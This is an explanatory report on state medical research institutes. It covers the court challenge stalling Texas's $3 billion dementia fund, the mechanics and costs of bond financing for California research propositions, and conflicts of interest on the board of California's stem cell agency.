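### Texas: a contest over voting machines

A lawsuit has stopped DPRIT more completely than the California case stopped CIRM, even though DPRIT does not need bond investors. On November 13, 2025, three voters without a lawyer challenged the statewide election held nine days earlier. They claimed the voting machines in 251 of the state's 254 counties had not passed proper accuracy tests and asked for a new election. The secretary of state's office, which tests and approves the machines, says they met state requirements.

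The same machines had counted the votes on 16 other amendments, which the plaintiffs did not challenge. One plaintiff, Shannon Huggins, said that she did not oppose dementia research and that the group had picked this amendment because of the large sum involved, according to Texas Public Radio's *How Texas’ voter-approved $3 billion dementia fund will fare in court* (2025). David Becker, a former voting rights lawyer at the US Justice Department, pointed out that checking a modest number of paper ballots would have been a simpler way to confirm the result, since voters had approved the measure by more than two to one.

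Governor Greg Abbott declared the result final on November 19, but noted that his certification could not take effect until the suit was resolved. At a hearing on December 2, a judge found that the plaintiffs had not formally notified two of the officials they were suing, and put off their request for an injunction.

On February 4, 2026, Judge Jan Soifer of Travis County dismissed the suit. The state had argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing, the right to bring a case, because they had suffered no injury distinct from that of other voters. Soifer gave no reasons for her ruling, according to Bloomberg Law's *Texas $3 Billion Dementia Research Fund Survives Voter Challenge* (2026). She also refused to block certification by injunction, but this made no practical difference. An appeal could keep the fund on hold until a higher court resolved the whole case, according to Langford, the Texas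 Tribune's health services reporter.

The plaintiffs appealed to the 15th Court of Appeals, which had not ruled by mid-November 2026. Three newly elected Democrats will replace the court's three Republican judges in January 2027, so the case may pass to a new panel, according to The Texas Tribune's *A $3 billion dementia fund languishes*.

Lawsuits had delayed Texas amendments before. In 2023, they briefly held up every amendment on the ballot, until the state's lawyers showed that the plaintiffs had not properly notified the secretary of state. In 2021, 63 percent of voters approved an amendment on county road bonds, but a trial court accepted the argument that its wording was too vague, and four years later it had still not taken effect.

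In 2025 the Texas Legislature responded with House Bill 16, a wide-ranging law on the courts that includes a provision to keep lawsuits from halting voter-approved amendments. It took effect on December 4, three weeks after the DPRIT suit began and too late to prevent the delay.

The wait has also given DPRIT's opponents in the legislature another chance to stop it. In November 2026 Representative Brian Harrison, a Republican who had opposed the institute from the start, filed House Bill 822, which would ask voters to abolish DPRIT and use the money for property tax relief. Because DPRIT has made no grants, the whole $3 billion is still available, and no laboratory would lose a grant.

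Harrison's bill may not get far. The incoming governor, Gina Hinojosa, and lieutenant governor, Vikki Goodwin, co-sponsored the bill that created DPRIT, as the Alzheimer's Association pointed out to The Texas Tribune. But the institute's original champion, Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick, lost his seat in the same election, and the new leaders have other priorities.

### How long each institute waited

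The table counts from each founding vote.

| Institute | Founding vote | First grants | First bond sale |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIRM | November 2, 2004 | Approved after 10 months, paid after 17 months (April 2006) | 35 months (October 2007) |
| CPRIT | November 2007 | 26 to 37 months (2010) | Unconfirmed |
| DPRIT | November 4, 2025 | None after 12 months | Not applicable, since its funding is cash |

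CIRM paid its first grants sooner after its vote than CPRIT made its first awards, even though a lawsuit was blocking CIRM's bonds. The Texas legislative calendar probably contributed to CPRIT's slower start. CPRIT depends on appropriations, and the legislature meets in regular session only in odd-numbered years, so its first chance at a regular budget after the November 2007 vote came in 2009.

### What a drafter can do

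Sponsors of a new measure cannot prevent lawsuits, but they can make them shorter and less damaging. One way is a validation suit, in which a public agency asks a court to confirm that its bonds are legal before it sells them. The judgment binds everyone, including people who took no part in the case, so investors need not fear a later challenge. California also lets opponents start such a case, called a reverse validation action, as the Bioethics Council did.

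That suit took 22 months from filing to the Supreme Court's final order. If the state had filed first, it might have saved a few months, but it would still have had to wait for a trial and appeals. Validation gives investors certainty, but a new institute needs other funding until the judgment is final.

Bridge finance can fund an institute until it can sell bonds, if the measure authorizes it in advance, as Proposition 71 did. A more cautious drafter would provide a start-up loan larger than Proposition 71's $3 million, so that the institute could begin work without asking the governor for help, but taxpayers would then lose more if a court struck the measure down.

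This would not have helped DPRIT, which has no authority to borrow money or approve grants until its amendment takes effect. CIRM's founding provisions were in force throughout its lawsuit, so its board could do both. Some universities have begun preparing anyway. The University of Texas at Dallas, for example, has given researchers seed money to develop projects they can later submit to DPRIT.

A severability clause provides that if a court strikes down one provision of a law, the rest should stand. Proposition 71 had one, and the Bioethics Council asked the court to rule that the invalid parts could not be separated from the whole. The court found nothing invalid, so it never had to apply the clause. The clause could have saved the institute if, for example, the court had struck down only the conflict-of-interest rules. But a severability clause cannot save an initiative that covers more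 than one subject, because California's constitution denies any effect to the entire measure. It also doesn't help when plaintiffs contest the election itself.

The detail in the measure's text was probably its most useful protection in the California case. The judges could answer the claim that the state had lost control by pointing to the named appointing officials, spending percentages and audits. Placing the agency in the constitution also helped because it led People's Advocate to concede that CIRM was legitimate.

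Proposition 38 has no such constitutional basis, and if the institute due to receive half its money is private, a plaintiff could invoke the same rule on state control. The state could reply that CIRM also lawfully funded private institutions, and that a state department will choose the recipient. But CIRM's grants went through competitive review by a public board, so the 2007 decision would not fully settle the question.

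In Texas, the legislature could have protected DPRIT by having House Bill 16 take effect before the election. A Texas bill can take effect immediately if two-thirds of each house vote for it, the same majority the legislature needed to put DPRIT on the ballot.

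## Paying with bonds: how it works and what it costs

Once a bond measure is safe from legal challenge, the state can begin to borrow. It borrows gradually while the institute is awarding grants and repays most of the debt afterward.

### From authorization to repayment

When voters approve a bond measure, they permit the state to borrow up to a stated sum. The state sells the bonds in batches to avoid paying interest on money the institute does not yet need.

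According to the State of California's *Statement of General Obligation Bond & Commercial Paper Debt* (2026), by June 30, 2026, the state had sold about $1.44 billion of the $5.5 billion in bonds that voters authorized for CIRM in November 2020. That is roughly $260 million a year, about half the measure's annual limit. The state's finance department planned to sell another $664 million over the next 12 months. Of the original $3 billion from 2004, only $18 million remained unsold, and the state had paid off about $2.2 billion.

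Between bond sales, California can raise cash by selling commercial paper, short-term notes that it pays off from a later bond sale. This lets the state fund a batch of grants without arranging a separate bond sale. California can have up to $2.45 billion of these notes outstanding at a time, according to the California State Treasurer's *Debt Affordability Report* (2025). In the 2024–25 fiscal year, it sold $837 million of bonds to pay off notes. The two stem cell measures accounted for about $49 million of notes in mid-2026. Ordinary investors buy these notes, unlike the ones that philanthropists bought from CIRM during the lawsuit.

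Both CIRM measures delayed the cost to the state budget. Proposition 71 postponed payments from general revenue for about five years and used bond proceeds to pay the interest in the meantime, as the Legislative Analyst's Office (2003) explained in its analysis of the draft measure. Proposition 14 did the same, so its first payments from general revenue were due in 2026, according to SPUR (2020), a San Francisco Bay Area policy group.

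This delay leaves less money for research. If a state sells $500 million of bonds at 4 percent and pays five years of interest from the proceeds, it spends $100 million on interest and has $400 million left for grants. The Center for Genetics and Society's *Prop. 71's fine print contains surprises* (2004) criticized the campaign for telling voters that the bonds would cost nothing for five years, when tens or hundreds of millions of research dollars would go to interest. The lawsuit reduced that sum by delaying the first bond sale until only about two years of the five-year period remained.

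After that, debt service comes from general revenue, and the legislature cannot cut it in a bad budget year. In California, only education has a higher claim on state money. CPRIT's bondholders have a similar priority in Texas.

### Why grants to companies can raise the interest rate

Investors accept a lower interest rate on most state bonds because they pay no federal income tax on the interest. Congress meant this exemption for public projects. In general, a bond loses the exemption if private businesses both use more than 10 percent of the money and provide more than 10 percent of the repayment. An institute could cross both limits if it gives grants to companies and then collects a share of their sales.

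Analysis Group, an economic consulting firm, described the Proposition 71 bonds as tax-free in its study of the measure. In 2005, the state treasurer was less sure that they would be tax-free and warned of $423 million in extra interest if they were not. That is equivalent to raising the interest rate by about 0.6 of a percentage point over 30 years.

Sponsors who promise taxpayers a large share of companies' revenue therefore make a measure easier to defend, but they can also make the borrowing more expensive. A state can limit the extra cost by selling taxable bonds only for the grants that need them. Proposition 38 bars for-profit companies from receiving grants, which should make the bonds' tax exemption easier to keep, although the state will still collect a share of licensing revenue.

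### Calculating the yearly payment

A state can repay a bond as a family repays a mortgage, in equal yearly payments that cover both interest and principal. The formula is:

payment = P × r / (1 − (1 + r)^−n)

P is the sum borrowed, r is the yearly interest rate and n is the number of yearly payments. For Proposition 38, P is $8.4 billion, so at 3 percent, interest in the first year would be $252 million. Over 20 years, the bottom of the fraction is 1 − 1.03^−20, or about 0.446. Dividing $252 million by 0.446 gives a payment of about $565 million a year, or $11.3 billion in total.

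This is within the range of $500 million to $600 million a year given in the Legislative Analyst's Office's *Proposition 38* (2026). The yearly payment and the total repaid depend heavily on the interest rate and the term. At 4.25 percent, the yearly payment would be $632 million. Extending the 3 percent loan to 30 years would cut the yearly payment to $429 million but raise the total repaid to $12.9 billion.

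The table collects the official estimates. Those for Propositions 71 and 14 come from the Legislative Analyst's Office (2004) and the Legislative Analyst's Office (2020). The Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 895 (Wiener)* (2026) gives an estimate for the $12 billion version of that bill, based on the interest rate at a recent state bond sale. The last row applies the committee's method to the $7.5 billion that will go to voters in 2028.

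| Measure | Principal | Yearly cost | Years | Total | Interest rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Proposition 71 (2004) | $3 billion | About $200 million | 30 | About $6 billion | 5.25% |
| Proposition 14 (2020) | $5.5 billion | About $260 million | About 30 | $7.8 billion | Roughly 2.5% (implied) |
| Proposition 38 (2026) | $8.4 billion | $500–600 million | About 20 | $10–12 billion | About 3% fits the range |
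| SB 895, $12 billion version | $12 billion | $715 million | 30 | $21.5 billion | 4.25% |
| SB 895, final version | $7.5 billion | About $447 million (calculated) | 30 | About $13.4 billion (calculated) | 4.25% |

These totals depend as much on interest rates as on the measures themselves. Proposition 71 was expected to cost a dollar of interest for every dollar borrowed, and Proposition 14 42 cents, mainly because rates had fallen. Rates have since risen. The committee calculated that if rates reached 5 percent, the $12 billion version of SB 895 would cost $781 million a year instead of $715 million.

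Estimates for the same measure can also differ because analysts assume different repayment periods. The Reason Foundation's *California Ballot Initiative Analysis* (2020) put the cost of Proposition 14 at $310 million a year for 25 years, or the same $7.8 billion in total. For Proposition 38, the Legislative Analyst's Office first estimated about $500 million a year for 25 years, then shortened the period to 20. Robert Kaplan's argument against the measure in the voter guide still used the older figure.

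The state may also repay faster than the estimates assume. The Proposition 14 bonds it had sold by mid-2026 all mature by 2041, within about 20 years of the vote. If later sales follow this pattern, yearly payments will be higher than on a 30-year schedule, and total interest will be lower.

### Why the total overstates the burden

Borrowing $8.4 billion will cost as much as $12 billion, as opponents of a bond measure can truthfully say. But that total is not adjusted for the fact that a dollar in 2047 is worth less than a dollar in 2027.

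Economists correct for this by discounting, which means working out how much money today would grow into each future payment. At a discount rate of 3 percent, the first $565 million payment, due in a year, is worth $548 million today. The last, due in 20 years, is worth $313 million. All 20 together are worth $8.4 billion, the sum borrowed. The payments on any loan are worth the sum borrowed when the discount rate equals the loan's interest rate, because that is how the payments are calculated.

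The state's borrowing rate is a sensible discount rate for comparing debt with cash, because if California paid $8.4 billion up front, it could not invest that money or use it to pay off older debt. The treasurer's office uses the same method for its own savings, reporting that refinancing old bonds in 2024–25 would save $464 million over their remaining life, or $341 million in present value.

The Legislative Analyst's Office adjusts only for inflation, and on that basis it estimated that paying for Proposition 38 with bonds would cost about 10 percent more than paying cash. The worked case gives the same result if inflation runs at 2 percent a year, since the payments would then be worth about $9.2 billion in today's prices. The office's *Overview of State Bond Debt* (2026) puts the extra cost at about 15 percent for a typical 30-year bond at 4 percent interest.

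Discounting is useful only for deciding whether to borrow or pay cash. If the research is not worth $8.4 billion, it is a bad purchase with either method.

### What the debt does cost

The main cost is that later legislatures have less money to spend as they choose. Proposition 38's payments will take about a quarter of 1 percent of California's general budget. Lawmakers cannot reduce these payments in a recession, so they have to cut schools, health care or other programs more deeply.

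Before the November 2026 election, California was repaying about $80 billion of bonds from general revenue, at about $6 billion a year. That was about 3 percent of revenue, compared with a historical average of about 4 percent. The treasurer puts the 2024–25 share at 3.59 percent, or 2.82 percent after subtracting federal subsidies and transfers from special funds. Proposition 38 and Proposition 1, a $10 billion housing bond that passed at the same election, will together add about $1 billion a year, or half a percent of revenue. California can afford this if its revenue holds up.

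Research bonds also reduce how much the state can borrow for other things. Before the 2026 vote, California already had another $40 billion in approved but unsold bonds. California requires voters to approve most new bonds but sets no overall ceiling on them. In Texas, Article III, section 49-j of the constitution bars the legislature from authorizing more debt if the yearly payments from general revenue would exceed 5 percent of the average general revenue of the previous three years.

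Texas has $608 of state debt per resident and California has $2,563, according to Moody's figures reproduced by the California State Treasurer. That is 0.9 percent of personal income in Texas and 3.0 percent in California. All three major rating agencies give Texas their highest rating and rate California two or three steps lower.

California's lower ratings have not made its borrowing much more expensive recently. In September 2022, investors wanted 0.4 of a percentage point more on California's 30-year bonds than on those of top-rated states, but by June 2025 there was no difference. The ratings have had little effect partly because Californians also avoid state income tax on the interest. The 4.25 percent that California paid at its recent sale is probably a fair guide to what Texas would pay for similar bonds. Changes in market interest rates matter more to both states. The benchmark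 rate for California's 30-year bonds rose by almost 0.8 of a percentage point in the year to June 2025.

The state has other costs, which are small next to the interest. It pays to manage the debt, and it pays banks, lawyers and rating agencies at each sale. Selling in stages means paying some of these fees repeatedly. The Senate Committee on Appropriations expected SB 895's new agency to cost $10 million to $20 million to set up and run, and to need a loan from general revenue before the first bond sale. Putting the measure on the ballot would cost up to $984,000 more.

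### The argument over borrowing for research

Supporters of research bonds mostly want steady money. The Trump administration cut more than 1,000 California science grants in 2025 (Zinshteyn, 2026, *Should California backfill science funding Trump cut?*). A laboratory that loses its grant may lose trained staff and years of work, and restoring the money later doesn't bring them back.

Supporters can also argue that borrowing is fair between generations, because the people who benefit from the research later help pay for it. The economist Richard Musgrave called this principle "pay-as-you-use" finance in *The Theory of Public Finance* (1959). It is the usual reason for borrowing to build a bridge, and it applies to research if the results last. Drug development is so slow that many of the people who benefit from research in 2028 will be paying taxes in the 2040s.

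Opponents doubt that they will. In his statement against Proposition 38, printed alongside the California Secretary of State's *Argument in Favor of Proposition 38*, Kaplan wrote that bonds suit highways and schools, which last a long time and have predictable benefits. Many promising lines of research never lead to a treatment. State Senator Brian Jones had similarly objected to a $10 billion climate bond because it used long-term debt for short-lived items such as job programs and van pools, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *Prop. 4 passes* (2024).

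Opponents' frequent objection that research money goes mostly on salaries is weak by itself, because much of the cost of a highway is also wages. The test is whether the work leaves something useful behind, and the official US economic accounts have counted research and development as investment since 2013 for this reason. Kaplan's point about uncertainty is much stronger. A state knows roughly what a bridge will do for 30 years, but it could finish paying for a research program that produced very little. Laboratory buildings are more like bridges in this respect, and SB 895 would allow borrowing for them.

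Proposition 38's supporters told voters it was "designed to pay for itself", because it returns 10 percent of revenue from funded discoveries to the state until it has covered the bonds and their interest. At that share, covering $10 billion to $12 billion would take $100 billion to $120 billion of revenue from those discoveries. By late 2019, CIRM's grantees had paid the state only $352,560, according to the Legislative Analyst's Office (2019). The office said Proposition 38's revenue could be significant but might take decades to offset the cost.

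The public also tends to notice borrowing less than taxes. James Buchanan and Richard Wagner argued in *Democracy in Deficit* (1977) that people support more public spending when they do not have to pay for it at once. Proposition 38, for example, raised no tax, although its payments will come to roughly $14 a year for each of California's 39 million residents. The state printed the yearly cost on the ballot, but voters did not have to decide which tax to raise or which program to cut to pay it.

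The condition of the budget also matters. The Los Angeles Times' *Prop. 14 stem cell bond holding onto lead* (2020) reported that Jeff Sheehy, a CIRM board member, opposed Proposition 14 because the state was taking on debt while it faced pandemic deficits. But legislatures are also most likely to cut research funded from the ordinary budget during a deficit. Borrowing is easiest to justify for research that would suffer badly from an interruption and could still be useful 20 years later. It is hard to justify for routine spending that recurs every year, because the state would then be paying for old and new research at the same time.

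### Appropriations or cash instead of bonds

A state could fund the same program by appropriating an equal sum each year for ten years, or by putting surplus cash into a fund at the start, as Texas did for DPRIT. The table compares the cost of providing $840 million a year for ten years, which comes to Proposition 38's $8.4 billion. It assumes that the state sells $840 million of bonds at the start of each year and repays each batch over 20 years, and that the bonds and the cash fund both carry 3 percent interest.

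| Cost to the state budget | Yearly appropriations | Staged bonds | Cash set aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | $840 million | $56 million | $7.4 billion |
| Year 5 | $840 million | $282 million | None |
| Year 10 | $840 million | $565 million | None |
| Year 15 | None | $565 million | None |
| Year 20 | None | $565 million | None |
| Year 25 | None | $282 million | None |
| Total over all years | $8.4 billion | $11.3 billion | $7.4 billion |

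Discounted at 3 percent, all three options cost about $7.4 billion, although their undiscounted totals are very different. The cash fund needs less than $8.4 billion because the unspent money earns interest. The choice therefore depends mostly on who pays, when they pay and who can stop the program.

Funding a research program through yearly appropriations gives the legislature the most chances to stop it. If a program has a 90 percent chance of avoiding a cut in each budget, and each year's decision is independent, its chance of avoiding cuts for ten years in a row is about 35 percent. At 95 percent a year, the chance is about 60 percent. In practice, cuts tend to cluster in recessions, when lawmakers look for large sums they can cut quickly. California faced a shortfall of $11.8 billion for 2025–26, and cancelling an $840 million research program would have closed about 7 percent of it.

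People who agree with Kaplan see this exposure as a reason to prefer appropriations, because the legislature can stop funding research that disappoints but must keep repaying bonds it has already sold. Bonds do not always remove the exposure. CPRIT still needs an appropriation to spend its bond money, so Texas pays interest on bonds for a program that its legislature can interrupt.

Setting cash aside avoids interest and leaves later taxpayers no debt to repay, but it requires a very large surplus. California's revenue swings widely. The treasurer's office described two years of unprecedented growth followed by a severe downturn that began in 2023–24. A state could create a research fund during a boom, but lawmakers would have to give up tax cuts, debt repayment or other spending.

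A large cash balance also attracts proposals to spend it on something else, such as the one to turn DPRIT's money into property tax relief. A cash fund therefore needs strong legal protection. Unsold bonds are less exposed to this risk because they are only permission to borrow, so there is no money yet to divert.

California voters approved a related measure, Proposition 2, in November 2026, according to *Multiple California ballot measures remain undecided as vote tally continues* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). It allows the state's emergency reserve to grow larger (California Budget & Policy Center, 2026). The reserve is meant to protect core services in a budget emergency and does not set money aside for research. But in a downturn, a larger reserve would reduce the legislature's need to cut programs that depend on yearly appropriations.

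## Choosing the board: conflicts of interest at California's stem cell agency

CIRM's governing board, the ICOC, decided who received the money California borrowed for stem cell research. Proposition 71 gave most of the board's seats to people with a professional or personal interest in the grants. An appeals court ruled in 2007 that this was legal, without having to decide whether it was wise. CIRM and outside reviewers have argued about whether it was wise ever since.

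### The 29 seats

Proposition 71 specified what kind of person would fill each seat and who would choose them. The table is based on the Little Hoover Commission's *Stem Cell Research* (2009).

| Seats | Who fills them | Who chooses them |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Executives of University of California campuses with medical schools | The chancellor of each campus |
| 4 | Executives of other California universities | Governor, lieutenant governor, treasurer and controller, one each |
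| 4 | Executives of California research institutes | The same four officials, one each |
| 4 | Executives of life science companies | The same four officials, one each |
| 10 | Patient advocates for particular diseases | The same four officials, two each; Senate and Assembly leaders, one each |
| 2 | Chair and vice chair | The four officials nominate, and the board elects |

Each patient advocate represented a disease or condition listed in the measure. The governor, for example, appointed advocates for Alzheimer's disease and spinal cord injury. Only the four company executives had to come from outside the field. When they were appointed, their firms could not be active in stem cell research or have applied for CIRM money, according to *CIRM's Governance Structure* (Institute of Medicine, 2013).

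Patient advocates and University of California executives served eight-year terms, other members served six-year terms, and all could serve a second term. An advocate could therefore stay on the board well beyond the ten years of funding that voters had approved. The board needed 65 percent of its members, or 19 people, present to do business. In December 2008, several members left a meeting after more than five hours, and the rest had to wait until morning to vote on a round of grants.

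The measure set separate requirements for the chair, including a record of stem cell advocacy and experience with state and federal lawmaking. It also told the board to consider candidates' knowledge of bond financing. Robert Klein, who had led the drafting, fitted the description so well that critics accused him of writing it for himself. He was the only candidate the four officials nominated.

### Why the drafters wanted interested experts

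The drafters expected politicians to be hostile, so they spread the appointments among several officials. The Little Hoover Commission later proposed giving most of the appointments to the governor. CIRM (2009) responded that this would threaten the agency's independence in a controversial field. A single governor opposed to embryo research could have filled the board with people who shared that view.

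They also wanted a board with knowledge of the whole path from laboratory discovery to clinical treatment, and CIRM's lawyer, James Harrison, gave this as a reason for its size. Klein told the commission that he had modelled it on the 26-member board that runs the University of California. Alan Trounson, then CIRM's president, said a large board was harder for any one group to capture. He had run Australia's national stem cell agency, where seven directors pushed for quick commercial results. That agency collapsed in 2008, after he left. His account suggests a risk with small boards, but it is a single case described by the agency's former head.

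Experts can advise an institute without having a vote, however, and Texas put its university leaders on a separate advisory committee. The Institute of Medicine found that in August 2012 none of CPRIT's 11 board members worked at an institution that received its grants, compared with 14 of CIRM's 28 sitting members. The stem cell programs of Maryland (7 of 15), New York (4 of 9) and Connecticut (3 of 12) fell in between. CPRIT still had a scandal over grant review that year, but its board shows that a state could get scientists' advice without letting their employers help run the institute. Proposition 38's council of university and institute representatives is closer to the California model.

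### One award from plan to vote

A $40 million award for genomics research shows what a board member with a conflict of interest could and could not do. David Jensen, a retired journalist who has followed CIRM since 2005, described the award in *Those linked to stem cell board received more than $2.1 billion*, published in Capitol Weekly.

1. The board approved a "concept plan" in 2012, which set the purpose and budget of the competition. No member had to withdraw, although some of their institutions were likely to benefit. The transcript records no votes against the plan.
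2. Scientists reviewed the applications in private. CIRM's review group has 15 scientists from outside California, who give the scores, and eight board members, who join the discussion. In this round, CIRM's staff failed to notice that one scientist, Lee Hood, had a conflict of interest. Another reviewer raised it at the end, and CIRM had to repeat the review later in 2013.
3. The board voted in January 2014. Conflicts and CIRM's rules barred 22 of the 29 members, and the remaining seven voted 6 to 1 for a group led by Stanford University.

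Board members had to recuse themselves from decisions in which they had an interest, but this rule applied only at the third step, not the first. University executives could still help decide that CIRM would spend $40 million on genomics.

In 2009 the board created a $47 million program to recruit leading scientists to California. Every award went to an institution with a past or present board member, according to the California Stem Cell Report's *California's $12 Billion Stem Cell Agency and Fresh Ruckus over Conflicts* (2021). Those institutions' representatives could not vote on the individual awards, but all of them had voted to create the program.

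In practice, the second step usually determines which applicants win. CIRM found in 2013 that its board had ratified 98 percent of the reviewers' decisions. The board had changed the recommendations more often earlier, 56 times while approving its first 295 grants. It mostly added applicants from the middle group and turned down only three from the top group.

CIRM asks its scientific reviewers about their financial interests but does not publish the answers. Board members feared that public disclosure would drive reviewers away. They also had a legal reason to insist that reviewers only made recommendations, because state law would probably require reviewers who made the final decision to disclose their interests publicly.

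Recusal also works less well when most of the board needs it. In one extreme case, seven of the 29 members decided how to distribute $271 million for research buildings. At the board's December 2008 meeting, all but six members had a conflict with at least one application. Michael Klausner, a Stanford law professor, told the Little Hoover Commission that members with conflicts can bring useful expertise, but that recusals should be rare. The commission worried that members might trade votes to support each other's institutions, but it did not report finding any such deal.

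### Members who helped their own institutions

Most of the documented incidents took place outside the vote. In December 2007 CIRM disqualified ten applications, worth $31 million in all, because five board members had signed letters supporting them. CIRM's interim president, Richard Murphy, wrote that the violations were innocent, since the members had signed as part of their jobs as medical school deans or institute presidents and thought the rules allowed it. His explanation is believable, because supporting researchers' applications is part of a dean's job. That is also why it is awkward to put deans on the board that awards the money.

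John Reed, a board member and head of the Burnham Institute, wrote a seven-page letter urging the board to overrule CIRM's reviewers, who had recommended against a $638,000 grant to his institute. Klein had suggested that he intervene. CIRM's staff immediately flagged the letter as a possible violation, and Reed temporarily stepped aside. The state's ethics agency, the Fair Political Practices Commission, warned him in 2009.

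Two other cases involved StemCells, Inc., a company founded by the Stanford researcher Irv Weissman, who had appeared in a television advertisement for Proposition 71. In 2012 the board awarded the company $40 million, although reviewers had twice rejected one of its two applications. Klein, who had left the board the year before, lobbied his former colleagues for the award.

In July 2014, the company named Trounson to its board of directors seven days after he left CIRM. He received $443,500 in pay and stock options over about two years. CIRM looked into his last month at the agency and found no evidence that he had tried to help the company, but it called its investigation "severely" limited. The ethics agency reported in 2015 that it had insufficient evidence of a violation. In September 2014, CIRM's board had adopted a rule asking employees to tell its lawyers when they begin job talks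 with a grantee or applicant, and barring those employees from decisions about the prospective employer.

No board member in these cases voted to give money to his or her own employer, so the recusal rule seems to have worked as intended. But the rule did little to stop people with influence over CIRM from writing a letter, lobbying a former colleague or accepting a job.

### Official reviews before 2012

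Early official audits dealt mainly with money and compliance. In 2007, as the Little Hoover Commission later recounted, the state auditor noted that CIRM's conflict rules for scientific reviewers were sometimes stricter than federal ones. CIRM counted a financial benefit of $5,000 from an applicant as a conflict, while the National Institutes of Health threshold was $10,000. This finding was reassuring about the reviewers but did not address the board's design.

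Two state senators, Sheila Kuehl and George Runner, asked the Little Hoover Commission to study that design in 2008. The commission held a public hearing, sent staff to the board's meetings and interviewed more than a dozen of its current and former members. The commission approved its June 2009 report by 8 votes to 1. It concluded that CIRM's method of awarding grants was largely defensible but that its governance was inadequate.

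The overlap between the chair's and the president's duties also divided the staff. Up to eight of the agency's 42 positions reported to the chair and vice chair, and the board and the agency had separate lawyers. David Baltimore, a Nobel laureate on the board, told his colleagues in 2006 that only Klein would set up an organization this way.

The commission recommended a board of 15 members with four-year terms, of whom the governor would appoint 11. The board would choose its own chair, and the president would manage all operations. Four of the 15 members would have no ties to institutions with CIRM grants. They could challenge the other members in debate, but the rest of the board could easily outvote them.

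The commission also wanted more openness, including a trial round in which CIRM would name all applicants. Connecticut's stem cell program already discussed applications in public and made the applicants' names available. Researchers there had predicted that applicants would withdraw, but officials told the commission that none did.

CIRM's board opposed the main recommendations. Its lawyers argued that restructuring the board would contradict the voters' intent, so the legislature could not do it even with the 70 percent vote that Proposition 71 required for amendments. Jeff Sheehy, a board member, complained in a comment on the blog California Stem Cell Report (2009) that CIRM had rejected the ideas before the board considered the report.

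The legal argument had some force, because the courts had given little guidance on how far the legislature could amend such a measure. But the board had been more flexible a few months earlier, in March 2009, when it had two nominees for vice chair and created a second position to keep both.

Senate Bill 1064 adopted some of the commission's less contentious ideas in 2010 but did not change the board's seats. Many board members shared the commission's view of their workload. In a survey the board commissioned in 2011, 90 percent said the board was too involved in operations and administrative detail.

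### The Institute of Medicine's report

CIRM paid the Institute of Medicine $700,000 for a broader review, hoping that a favorable report would help persuade voters to renew its funding. *California stem cell agency needs overhaul* (Chang, 2012) reported that sponsors of such studies have no influence over the research and cannot see drafts. A group of 13 experts led by Harold Shapiro, a former president of Princeton University, worked for 17 months and published its report in December 2012.

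The panel praised much of CIRM's work but found that almost every board member had a personal or financial stake in how the agency spent its money. It did not look for misconduct, so reporting none does not clear the board, though CIRM's defenders have sometimes treated it that way.

The panel defined a conflict of interest as bias, which even honest people can have. It cited psychological research showing that people with something to gain tend to judge evidence in their own favor and cannot see that they are doing so. On this view, the patient advocates had conflicts too. An advocate for Parkinson's disease might value a Parkinson's project too highly without gaining financially, but CIRM's rules covered only financial interests.

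Most board members who answered the panel's questionnaire said that personal interests played no part in their work. One found it "hard to tell" because so much happened in private. Another made the best case for the existing board, suggesting that members with different interests would keep one another from making reckless decisions. That may work when interests compete, but the argument is less convincing when most members would benefit from the same thing, such as more money for university laboratories.

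The panel also objected to the overlap between the board and management. Twelve of CIRM's 53 staff reported to the chair, and the chief financial officer reported to both the chair and the president. CIRM had had five presidents since 2006, counting acting and interim ones, and four chief scientific officers. The panel thought confusion over who was in charge might have contributed to this turnover. It was more concerned that a board that helps run an agency cannot judge impartially how well the agency is run.

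It recommended that CIRM:

- give the president responsibility for daily management and leave the board to set strategy and supervise;
- give independent members a majority without enlarging the board, and guarantee no institution a seat;
- remove board members from the grant review group and replace the patient advocates there with others from outside the board;
- extend its conflict rules to nonfinancial interests, such as a connection to a particular disease.

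These changes would also have taken the choice of individual grants away from the board.

The panel accepted that the original structure had made sense in 2004, because it protected CIRM from political pressure and helped the agency start quickly. But Proposition 71 had not provided for independent supervision of the agency. By 2012 federal policy had changed and CIRM was well established, so the state had less reason to go without that supervision.

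### The board's compromise

CIRM's new chair, Jonathan Thomas, responded in January 2013 with a plan that did not need approval from the legislature or voters. The 13 board members from institutions with CIRM grants would voluntarily stop voting on any grant. The plan also limited rejected applicants' appeals to the board. By October 2012, 32 percent of these appeals had succeeded, and the Institute of Medicine thought this undermined the reviewers.

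Shapiro said there was "certainly" a gap between the plan and his panel's recommendations, according to California Healthline's *IOM Official Says CIRM's Plan To Reduce Conflicts of Interest Falls Short*. He said the recommendations belonged together and that he wished CIRM had moved closer to them. Thomas answered that changing the law would take much longer, according to California Healthline's *CIRM Says Proposals Are Fastest Way To Reduce Conflicts of Interest*.

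Both had a point. CIRM removed most institutional members from final award decisions, which dealt with the most obvious conflict and had almost no downside. But those members kept their seats and continued to approve the concept plans. Thomas later said the plan had put financial conflicts "to bed once and for all", and in 2019 he told the board that no award had ever involved an actual conflict. He may have been right if a conflict means a member voting on money for their own employer, but the Institute of Medicine meant something broader.

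### What the 79 percent figure counts

Critics often cite Jensen's finding that, by mid-2020, 79 percent of CIRM's award money ($2.1 billion of $2.7 billion) had gone to 25 institutions with direct or indirect links to past or present board members. An institution could count even if its representative had left the board years before the award. Jensen's figure for 2012 was 92 percent, and it fell as CIRM began to fund a wider range of recipients. The Little Hoover Commission's count in 2009 was just over 80 percent.

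Much of this number follows from how Proposition 71 allotted the board's seats. Five went to the University of California campuses with medical schools, and others went to executives of leading private universities and institutes. These institutions have the most scientists, laboratories and patients for clinical trials in California. Stanford, UCLA, UC San Diego, UC San Francisco and UC Davis together received $1.27 billion by 2020, or 47 percent of the total. All five would probably do well in any fair competition for medical research money in the state. The Little Hoover Commission, which criticized the board's design, thought a board with no ties to the main recipients would very likely have chosen them too.

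The figure measures how often potential conflicts arose, but not how often conflicts changed decisions. A better test would compare linked and unlinked applicants with similar review scores, especially where the board overruled its reviewers.

Even if the same universities would have won, a more independent board might have run different competitions. CIRM's building program may be an example. It spread construction money among 12 institutions, though a few larger shared laboratories might have been more efficient. The commission suspected that the aim was partly to keep supporters happy. This kind of bias affects what the money is for, so a list of winning institutions would not reveal it.

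### A larger board after 2020

When Klein wrote Proposition 14, the 2020 renewal, he enlarged the board from 29 members to 35 but did not create an independent majority. Eight board members still sit on the grant review group. CIRM and Proposition 14 left most of the 2012 recommendations unadopted, according to the California Stem Cell Report's *California's $5.5 Billion Stem Cell Boost* (2020).

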